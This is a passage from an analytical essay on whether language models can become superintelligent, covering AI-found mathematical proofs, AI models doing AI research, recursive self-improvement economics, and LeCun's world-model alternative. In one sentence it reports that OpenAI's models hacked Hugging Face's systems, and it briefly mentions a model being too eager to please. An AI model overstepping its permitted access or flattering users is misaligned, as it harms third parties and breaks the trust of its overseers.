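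*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for another remedy, a curriculum in which developers plan the order and difficulty of the problems. Practice on easier problems could raise a model's chance of solving a harder one from one in a million to one in 100, and the model can then learn from the harder problem too.

Both sides may be right, because small improvements at each step multiply over a long proof. A model that gets each step right half the time would complete a 100-step proof about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. If practice on shorter proofs raised its success rate to 99% per step, it would complete the proof 37% of the time. In a sense the training added nothing, since the original model could already produce every step, but no computer could have found the proof by sampling from that model. The experiments by Yue and colleagues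 also used open models from early 2025, which had practised far less than the systems that produced the results below.

### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, agree with the sceptics that human data will not take AI much further in fields such as mathematics, programming and science. No existing text contains the theorems and technologies that people have yet to discover. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years, instead of from short conversations.

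They also warn that learning from human reasoning can limit a model to the ideas of its time. A model trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. To get further, either model would have had to make predictions, run experiments and see which ideas failed.

Their best evidence comes from fields with exact rules. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go and chess by playing against itself, without any human games. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, started from about 100,000 human-made formal proofs and generated about 100 million more through practice.

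Their examples from everyday life are less convincing. They suggest that a fitness assistant could learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and step count. But an assistant can raise a step count without making anyone fitter, whereas a correct proof of the right theorem is exactly what the mathematician wanted.

Sutton went further in 2025, when he told Patel that he considers language models a poor starting point because they learn to imitate people and have no goal in the world. The mathematical results since then came from language models that had first learned from human text, which suggests that imitation is a better start than he thought.

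### From found papers to open problems

The first big claim was a mistake. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found solutions that were already published. Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site means he doesn't know of a solution.

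Scores on tests with known answers then rose quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the set in between, reducing it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But the corrections can't explain such a large gain. Open problems were harder, and a run with a fixed budget solved 2 of the 68 in FrontierMath Erdős.

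Companies also use unreleased models on famous questions. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. One of the ten results concerned a long-standing question in group theory. A critic told Scientific American that OpenAI's announcement had left out two recent papers in which people had brought the solution closer.

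In September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem of whether equations for the motion of fluids can break down. OpenAI's version adds an outside force. OpenAI used some 10,000 cooperating agents. The work took about 88 hours, plus 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had also been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

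### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost per result at $100 to $1,000.

OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 21% are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching. Experts cared about many of the questions. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin had worked for years on 16 of them, e15 reports, and wept when he saw the release.

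The model attempted about 4,000 problems, so the published results cover about 9% of them. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks OpenAI should also list the problems the model failed to solve.

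One manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann Hypothesis of 1859 places them all on the line at 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing region at the edge of the strip. The manuscript proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below $x$ differs from the predicted number by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. The full hypothesis would lower that limit to roughly $x^{1/2}$. For $x=10^{16}$, the two limits are about $10^{14}$ and $10^{8}$.

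Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* describes a sign error that ruined one paper and two others that depended on it. OpenAI also repaired 14 manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

Even larger claims followed. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in the strict mathematical sense. OpenAI and Anthropic also each posted a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that any program for solving a certain puzzle about true and false statements must, in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially with the number of statements.

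On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. People claim to have proved it every year, and almost all of them are wrong, as Maier points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the language and its main mathematical library, certified both the statement and the proof. They ran several independent checking programs, two of which have been proven unable to accept a false proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

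We know how Alpöge and Claude divided the work only from Alpöge's account. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that has no direct counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge proposed replacing that technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he credits Claude with the crucial steps and isn't yet an expert in the parts it supplied. The machine-written draft is more than 250,000 pages long.

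### What people and programs have checked

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but people have to check that the statement matches the famous problem. The table is current as of the end of November 2026, except where it gives an earlier date.

| Result | Checked in Lean | Comparison with the original problem | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann Hypothesis | Whole proof | Two Lean organisations confirmed it | A proof people can read |
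| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | Whole proof, about 1 million lines | Five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted it | The written proof, unpublished on 10 November |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Whole proof | A Cambridge team thinks the code solves the problem | A paper that matches the code |
| No zeta zeros beyond 7/8 | Whole proof, repeated outside OpenAI | Short statement that uses the standard definition | Little |
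| The 372 results of 6 October as a whole | About 42% of the main results | No outside confirmation by 10 October | Any Lean check of more than half |

*OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found different proofs in the Lean code and the paper for the Navier–Stokes entry. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. The theorem is probably true, but Lean didn't check the proof in the paper.

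The Yang–Mills committee does "not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The result does not address the second half of the prize problem, the mass gap. Edward Witten, who helped formulate the problem, guesses that a solution to that half is "pretty far off".

Experts can more easily understand the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A group including the people who proposed the hypothesis examined and explained OpenAI's proof at the company's request, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation within a month. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) still treated the companies' results as claims in early December.

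The unformalised manuscripts from October are the least certain. Sutherland expects most to be correct or fixable and some to contain serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The Riemann proof doesn't yet officially qualify for the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize. The institute requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

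### New ideas or old ones combined

The simplest imitation argument, that models can only copy what people have written, is now false, because nobody had written a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis for a model to copy. A sceptic can still argue that models only recombine human ideas, and several of the results fit that description. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". The paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together.

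But human mathematicians also combine old methods, and they get credit when nobody else saw that the combination would work. The mathematician Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined proving the zeta result without also proving the full hypothesis. If a machine can find combinations that generations of specialists missed, the distinction between recombining and inventing is of little use in predicting its limits.

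Choosing the problem is another part of original work. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of its questions itself, because those questions seem too specialised, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at the company to have asked. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked whether it had. In the Riemann case, a human chose both the problem and the general approach.

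These results are strong evidence against the premise that superintelligence needs what text leaves out, at least for proving theorems. Lacking a body didn't stall the models in mathematics, the field where eyes and hands seem to matter least. The results don't show which part of the training made the difference. The companies haven't published how they trained these models, and Alpöge didn't say in his announcement which version of Claude he used. Practice on problems with checkable answers is a likely cause, but larger models, better pretraining and thousands of agents working together may also have contributed.

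### Fields without an exact checker

Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. TheZvi quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* and adds that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. How widely Yudkowsky's claim applies depends on how much intellectual work people can definitely test.

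Checking a proof doesn't measure how well it explains anything. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A mathematician in ACS Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. So the same model can do superb work that a program can check but explain it poorly, which only a reader can judge. This contrast may partly reflect OpenAI's priorities. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other researchers better than before, and OpenAI has promised clearer writing in future releases.

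Engineering can gain some of this certainty. Companies hope to use the same tools to prove that a chip or an aircraft's control software meets its specification. But engineers must still decide whether the specification describes a safe aircraft, just as mathematicians must decide whether a Lean file states the right problem. In physics, only an experiment can show whether a calculation describes nature. Matt Pines, whose company Physical Superintelligence builds AI tools for research, makes this point in UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

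Even an exact check may settle only part of a question. Eurasia Review describes a route through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone with the data could confirm that the route visited every place and add up its length. Researchers needed another fourteen months, and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one machine, to prove that no shorter route existed. People usually want a good plan, not just a valid one, so a program that can only confirm validity gives a weaker training signal than a proof checker does.

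In business and politics, the results are also slow and noisy. A model can attempt a theorem 100 times in an afternoon, but it can't run 100 copies of the same shop for a year under identical conditions. Developers can use simulations or ratings instead, but simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones, and ratings probably helped make Claudius too eager to please.

Skill learned in fields where answers can be checked might still carry over to other fields. Han and colleagues found that text about code and mathematics improved a model's reasoning about pictures, and long reasoning helped language models with Chollet's puzzles. But Sutskever complains that models generalise much worse than people. Researchers could test this directly by giving one copy of a pretrained model extra practice on proofs and another copy the same amount of ordinary training. Experts would then judge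 both on legal advice or medical cases without knowing which was which.

The range of work that can be checked is also growing. Long proofs in ordinary language were hard to grade in February 2026, but by September a model could translate its own proof into Lean in less than a day. Other fields might similarly gain better checkers, but only where people can state exactly what counts as success. AI research is an especially important case because some of its results are easy to measure and others take years to judge.

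## Language models doing AI research

Unlike other intellectual work, AI research produces better AI. A language model that did it well could build a superintelligent system without becoming superintelligent itself. Language models could then be a first step toward superintelligence even if there is a limit to how capable they can become.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic version of the argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Researchers now call this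 process recursive self-improvement.

Good's argument started with a machine that already surpassed people at everything, which the ceiling argument says language models cannot become. The modern version needs only a system that does AI research as well as the people who do it now. Nearly all of that work happens on computers, so an agent can run experiments and see the results without a body. The system it develops next could have any design, including one that learns from video or controls a robot. To refute the modern version, a sceptic has to show that language models will stall below the level of a good AI researcher, not just below superintelligence.

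Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Machines could take over all AI research without causing an explosion if improvements became harder to find faster than the machines got better at finding them.

### When each improvement comes sooner

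A simple model gives the condition for acceleration. Let $S$ be the quality of AI software and $E$ the total amount of research done so far, both equal to 1 at the start. Suppose that each doubling of $E$ brings $r$ doublings of $S$:

$$S = E^{r}$$

Suppose also that research speed rises in proportion to $S$, so that software twice as good does twice as much research per month. To double $S$, researchers must multiply $E$ by $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling of quality therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the one before, but the research now goes twice as fast. If $T_n$ is the time that the $n$th doubling takes, then

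$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n}=\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}.$$

The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes 12.

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 10.7 | 12 | 16.2 |
| Third | 9.5 | 12 | 21.7 |
| Tenth | 4.2 | 12 | 174 |

Progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With $r$ at 1.2, the times for all future doublings add up to about 110 months, which would mean infinitely good software in a little over nine years. Software can't become infinitely good, so $r$ would have to fall at some point, and a value above 1 today would show only that progress could speed up for a while.

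Above all, the model leaves out computing power and experiments. It treats research as pure thinking, but someone with an idea for a better network usually has to train networks to find out whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into final training runs, while experiments used the rest. If AI produced ten times as many ideas and the company had no more chips, it would have to delay testing most of them. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but an idea that works only in very large networks still has to be tested in one.

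The model also leaves out data and money. A shortage of good training data could slow progress even if ideas were plentiful. Money could speed it up, since better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how close AI models are to doing long projects alone. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve of the form

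$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is the time a skilled person needs, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is $h$, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. It refers to the person's working time, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, lists a horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months, down from seven. It lists about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7, while METR's revised table of January 2026 lists one hour, so the exact values depend on the version of the test.

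METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned in May that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the horizon, METR needs enough tasks on which the model often fails, and it has too few tasks that take people several days. The measure therefore stopped being informative just as companies began to report that models were doing parts of their research.

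A 50% success rate is also a low standard for unsupervised work. The tasks that Mythos Preview completed 80% of the time took people only about three hours. And METR's tasks have clear success criteria, whereas a researcher often has to decide what would count as success.

### What the companies report

Outsiders can't watch a model work inside the companies that develop it, so most evidence about AI doing AI research comes from firms that sell AI. Anthropic has published the most, including all the figures in this table.

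| Measure | Earlier value | Later value | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Count of Anthropic's code |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 | Count of Anthropic's code |
| Speed-up of a program that trains a small model | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 | Timing, with checks for correctness |
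| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, six months earlier | 76%, May 2026 | Claude |
| Choosing a better next step than the researcher did | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Claude |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic's models, using internal records |

Merged code has passed review and become part of the company's software. Its volume is a poor measure of its value, and Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output with Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR found that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, as The Decoder reports.

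The 52-fold speed-up is more impressive because it was measured by timing the program, which also had to pass a set of correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times faster. But people had set the goal in advance, and improving training code is only one part of AI research.

The comparison of next steps tests judgement more directly, but it favours the models because Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour. The model had to beat a choice already known to be poor, so the rise from one model to the next is more informative than the 64% itself.

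Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI to measure how much of the work Claude leads. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5, but more than 90% was at AL3 or above, which means that AI at least collaborates closely with people. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting share as 1% in March instead of under 1% in February, a difference that matters little.

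If the 26% of the work that Claude leads is measured in working time, and Claude finished its share instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster, not 26%. The gain would be smaller if Claude's share still took time, and larger if Claude also helped with the rest. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. Until they report, the figures depend on the company's own records and on ratings by its own models.

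OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that OpenAI's results on real research tasks had stayed flat even as its models improved on other measures.

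Companies can also slow this kind of progress on purpose. OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the startup Hugging Face's systems, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

### Two papers the experts rejected

Independent researchers have tested whether an agent can handle a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when new tabular data differ from the data on which a model can be trusted. An agent tried to answer each paper's central question without seeing the paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's work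 as they would a conference submission.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for graphics processors, and full access to the web. They read the literature, repaired faulty equipment settings and ran hundreds of hours of experiments, with human help only for one bug in the surrounding software. When the researchers had asked collaborators to predict whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, nine of the eleven who answered expected that they would.

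However, the papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original authors, but abandoned them after small and poorly designed tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways to detect unfamiliar data, failed, and concluded that no method of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed this paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

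The agents could also have another copy of the model review their drafts. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same criticisms that the human experts later made. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Claudius had reacted similarly to criticism of its discounts.

As a possible remedy, Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use the reviewers' verdicts as grades in reinforcement learning, much as they use proof checkers in mathematics. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable.

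Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software, produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't unique to Claude. The results may still become outdated quickly, because GPT-6 Astra has since done far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

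The agents needed to judge whether a failed test meant the idea was wrong or the test was bad. They might learn to do this from working on projects or through a better learning method, but not from having a camera or a body.

People disagree about how much AI progress depends on such judgement. Anthropic argues that big ideas, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, it says, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. In Anthropic's example, agents looked for ways to have a weak model supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Agents closed 97%, using $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, so the agents could always check whether an idea had helped. Kirgis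 and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much work at leading companies is of this kind and how much resembles their two papers.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI already improves itself fast enough to keep accelerating. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition is

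$$r\times \varepsilon_{R,C}\times \varepsilon_{C,A}>1.$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, as in the simple model. The second factor, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%. The third, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is the percentage by which capability rises when software becomes 1% more efficient. The simple model assumed that the last two factors multiply to 1, while Cunningham and colleagues try to measure them.

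They set $r$ at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Past data suggest that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With $r$ at 1, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

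To see whether AI has reached that threshold, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no help at the start and quadrupled their output by the end, as Anthropic's staff estimated, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point. In the simple model, doubling software efficiency would then raise research effort by just under half instead of doubling it. If companies stopped adding staff and chips, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last. Progress hasn't slowed this way because companies keep adding both.

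The fourfold estimate is generous. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August Risk Report described research as significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. With a twofold speedup, the same calculation gives only about 4% per point.

Other choices would favour the optimists. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that software efficiency rises tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. If research inputs still tripled, $r$ would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below their estimate of 9%. That combination is probably too favourable, because research inputs have also been growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. There may also have been a recent rise that doesn't show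 in the average since early 2025, because a point gained by a model that barely helps researchers is worth less than one gained by a model that runs experiments for them.

The best available estimate is that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger, though the margin of error is wide enough that it may already be self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold, comparing the gain from each round of improvement with how much harder the research has become. Neither analysis ties the threshold to a particular level of intelligence, since crossing it also depends on how long experiments take and how easy improvements are to find.

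Even a strong feedback loop can stall. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and agents can improve only one. If they make it 100 times more efficient, the total computing power needed falls by slightly less than half, and further work on that process can save little more. Anthropic has run into a version of this problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, human reviewers became the bottleneck. Anthropic has since had Claude review every proposed change too, and found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

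### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes the most thorough case against runaway self-improvement, raising five objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that we have good reason to expect them to keep improving until they exceed us as much as we exceed mice.

- An extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often ends, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted an infinite human population by 2026.
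- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine tenths of a computation become instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the computation becomes only ten times faster.
- Machines need energy, factories and money, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
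- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best steady, linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding.

Thorstad also responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, who expects an intelligence explosion. Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines, citing the large difference between what Alan Turing and an average person could design. Thorstad replies that one example from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, can't show that the pattern will last. He adds that many people as intelligent as Turing could not have designed a computer.

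In Nick Bostrom's model, intelligence improves at a rate equal to the design effort applied divided by the difficulty of further improvement. If difficulty falls as intelligence rises, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Bostrom supported the assumption of falling difficulty with Moore's law, supposing that chip capacity had kept doubling with roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

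Bostrom's assumption fails after that correction, but progress could still accelerate. If chips doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled only a little more than four times. The return $r$ for chips was therefore about 5, far above 1. Ideas did become harder to find, but slowly enough that progress would have accelerated if better chips had done proportionately more of the research. That didn't happen because people designed the chips. So the growing difficulty of finding ideas is a weaker argument against acceleration than it looks once machines do the research.

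His last objection, to the word "proportionately", is harder to answer. One reply is that growth can look linear or exponential depending on the scale. In chess ratings, every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizons have since grown exponentially, at least until the measure ran out of tasks, but a model that can finish tasks twice as long isn't obviously twice as intelligent. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating only how much research effort rises when software improves, which doesn't depend on the scale used for intelligence. They estimate that effort rises by less than half when software efficiency doubles, which supports Thorstad's objection for now.

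Bottlenecks and physical limits would eventually end an intelligence explosion. But if research went ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year, and that might be enough to reach superintelligence. Software can also improve without new factories. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not severely hinder modest steps beyond present knowledge. His objections are much stronger against a Singularity than against a gradual route from language models to something more intelligent than people.

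### Whether a language model could find its replacement

A strong feedback loop might improve only the abilities that programs can measure. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. Agents could keep making training cheaper and become excellent at programming and mathematics, while the models they produced still made serious mistakes in other work, such as mismanaging a shop or flooding a kitchen. In that case, the feedback loop would bring language models to their limit sooner without raising it.

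The outcome would be different if the agents found a better way of learning. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a narrow system built to get higher benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps updating its weights while in use. That would supply much of what Sutskever thinks language models lack, and a system using the algorithm could learn physical or social skills from experience. Evolution produced such a method without understanding it, so an AI system apparently doesn't have to learn that way already to find one.

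A program can also score part of this search by counting how many examples a small network needs before it performs well on unfamiliar tasks. Agents could test thousands of ideas this way. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August.

However, a method that works in a small network may fail in a large one. The agents' success at having a weak model supervise a stronger one didn't carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much past progress in algorithms had helped mainly at large scale, where each test is expensive. Someone would have to decide which ideas deserve such a test despite disappointing early results, and both agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours.

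## World models trained on video: the main alternative

Yann LeCun thinks language models should be replaced by a system built around a world model that learns mainly by watching. The system, which he proposed in the 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, would estimate the state of its surroundings, predict where different actions would lead, and choose the ones that best served its goals. Most proponents of the ceiling argument describe only what language models lack, but LeCun also proposes a way to supply it, so researchers can build his alternative and test whether it does better.

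He supports his case with two calculations, one about data and one about errors.

### How much a four-year-old has seen

In July 2026 LeCun told a Paris conference that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports. In the version of the calculation that he was giving by 2025, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have some two million fibres between them, and each carries about one byte a second:

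$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600\ \text{s} \times 2\times10^{6}\ \text{bytes/s} \approx 1.15\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens, at three bytes each, has taken in about $0.9\times10^{14}$ bytes. The child has therefore taken in slightly more data, even though the model's text would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. Video is also plentiful. LeCun points out that people upload about 16,000 hours of it to YouTube every half hour.

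The estimate is very rough. In 2024 LeCun assumed that each fibre carried ten times as much data, and concluded that the child had seen fifty times as much data as the largest models. Both versions count all the signals in the nerve, most of which repeat each other. By the lower estimate, a child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes, but learns hardly anything after the first glance.

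Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human thought and behaviour run at only about 10 bits a second. At that rate, four years of waking life come to about 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's figure. This probably understates how much people learn, because it counts only the information they act on, not everything their brains store.

LeCun replies that redundancy is useful. A network that learns by predicting the hidden parts of a scene from the visible parts can succeed only if the parts are related. Redundancy is therefore a good reason to train on video, but it also means that the number of bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn. People blind from birth grow up intelligent without this visual data, although they have touch and hearing.

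### Errors that multiply

The second calculation concerns long answers. If each token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens contains no errors is

$$P=(1-e)^n.$$

With an error rate of 1% and 500 tokens, $P$ is about 0.7%. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* repeats the argument and attributes language models' incoherence in long tasks to these compounding errors.

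LeCun's formula assumes that every token is equally risky and that the model can't fix a mistake. In practice, many tokens are nearly certain, such as the second half of a long word. If only ten of the 500 tokens involved a real choice, each with a 1% risk of error, the whole answer would be correct 90% of the time. Models also check their work. Even with a 1% risk on every token, a model that found and fixed 99 of every 100 errors would produce an answer with no errors left 95% of the time. Agents now finish tasks that take people many hours, which would be practically impossible if errors multiplied as they do in the formula.

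Errors that depend on each other can still do damage. A model that misunderstands a question may misunderstand it again when it checks its answer. That problem calls for better checking, but it doesn't show that predicting tokens must fail.

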